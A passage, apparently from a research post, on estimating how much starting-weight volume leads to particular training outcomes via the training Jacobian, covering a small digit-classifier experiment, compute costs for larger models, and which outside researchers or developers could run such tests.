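where |det J| is the product of the Jacobian's singular values, the factors by which training stretches or shrinks different directions. If training shrinks one direction to a hundredth of its length and leaves the others unchanged, a final region collects its starting points from a region 100 times as large. Apart from a change in prior density between start and finish, −ln |det J| is the log density that enters the density ratio in Scherlis and Belrose's equation. The volume claim predicts that this quantity differs less between good and bad solutions than their log volumes do. A larger difference in favor of the solutions with less volume would count against it.

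Belrose and Scherlis calculated the full matrix for a 4,810-weight network trained on handwritten digits. About 3,000 of its singular values were extremely close to one, so training left changes in those directions almost untouched. Training stretched about 500 directions and clearly shrank about 750. Changes in the untouched directions had virtually no effect on predictions for test images but did affect predictions for images of random noise.

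Directions that training doesn't change don't contribute to the density ratio, which fits the volume claim. The result also suggests that a network's behavior on inputs very unlike its training data may come partly from its random starting weights. But random noise is an extreme case, and the experiment didn't test unusual inputs that a person would recognize.

The main confounder is that J describes only small changes around one starting point. The approximation held for changes of up to 1,000 units along an untouched direction, but broke down somewhere between 0.1 and 1 along the most stretched direction. The starting points that lead to a behavior may extend far beyond the range where the approximation holds, or lie in many separate places.

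The other obstacle is the size of J, which has 3.8 billion entries for a network with 61,706 parameters. Finding the singular values for that network took hundreds of processor-days. For Pythia 31M, J would have nearly 10¹⁵ entries and need about four petabytes of storage. Belrose and Scherlis suggest randomized methods, which would estimate some properties of J without storing all of it.

The Jacobian J may be more practical to compute for fine-tuning that trains few parameters. Gröger and colleagues trained about 40,000 parameters in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for which J has only 1.6 billion entries. Each column takes at least as much compute as one extra training run, so with three million training tokens J would take at least 750 GPU-hours. Repeating the fine-tuning and counting outcomes takes less compute for any outcome that appears in a few thousand runs. J would be worth computing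 only for rarer outcomes, where its approximation is also hardest to check.

### Who can run the tests

Outsiders can run the fine-tuning comparison, the optimizer test and the volume-estimate check on any open-weight model that fits on their hardware. The density-of-states test doesn't require a pretrained model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so the results would need some extrapolation to frontier systems, but much less than results from MNIST do.

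A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through a developer's online service usually can't see or change the weights. The customer can count how often a shortcut appears, but only the developer can test noisy copies of the model or start each run from a different noisy copy. For a 700-billion-parameter model, 100 times the size of the earlier example, 1,500 fine-tuning runs would take about 13,000 GPU-hours. Testing the noisy copies would take about 150,000 GPU-hours if one in 100 reached the set loss.

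To test claims about pretraining, researchers need the training text, code, settings and preferably the starting weights, in addition to the final weights. Many of the studies use the Pythia models because they come with all of these, but most developers of large models release much less. Repeating a frontier pretraining run hundreds of times is too expensive even for its developer. A developer that trains a series of small models before a large one could instead vary the seeds of the small models and report how the frequencies of ambiguous behaviors change with model size.
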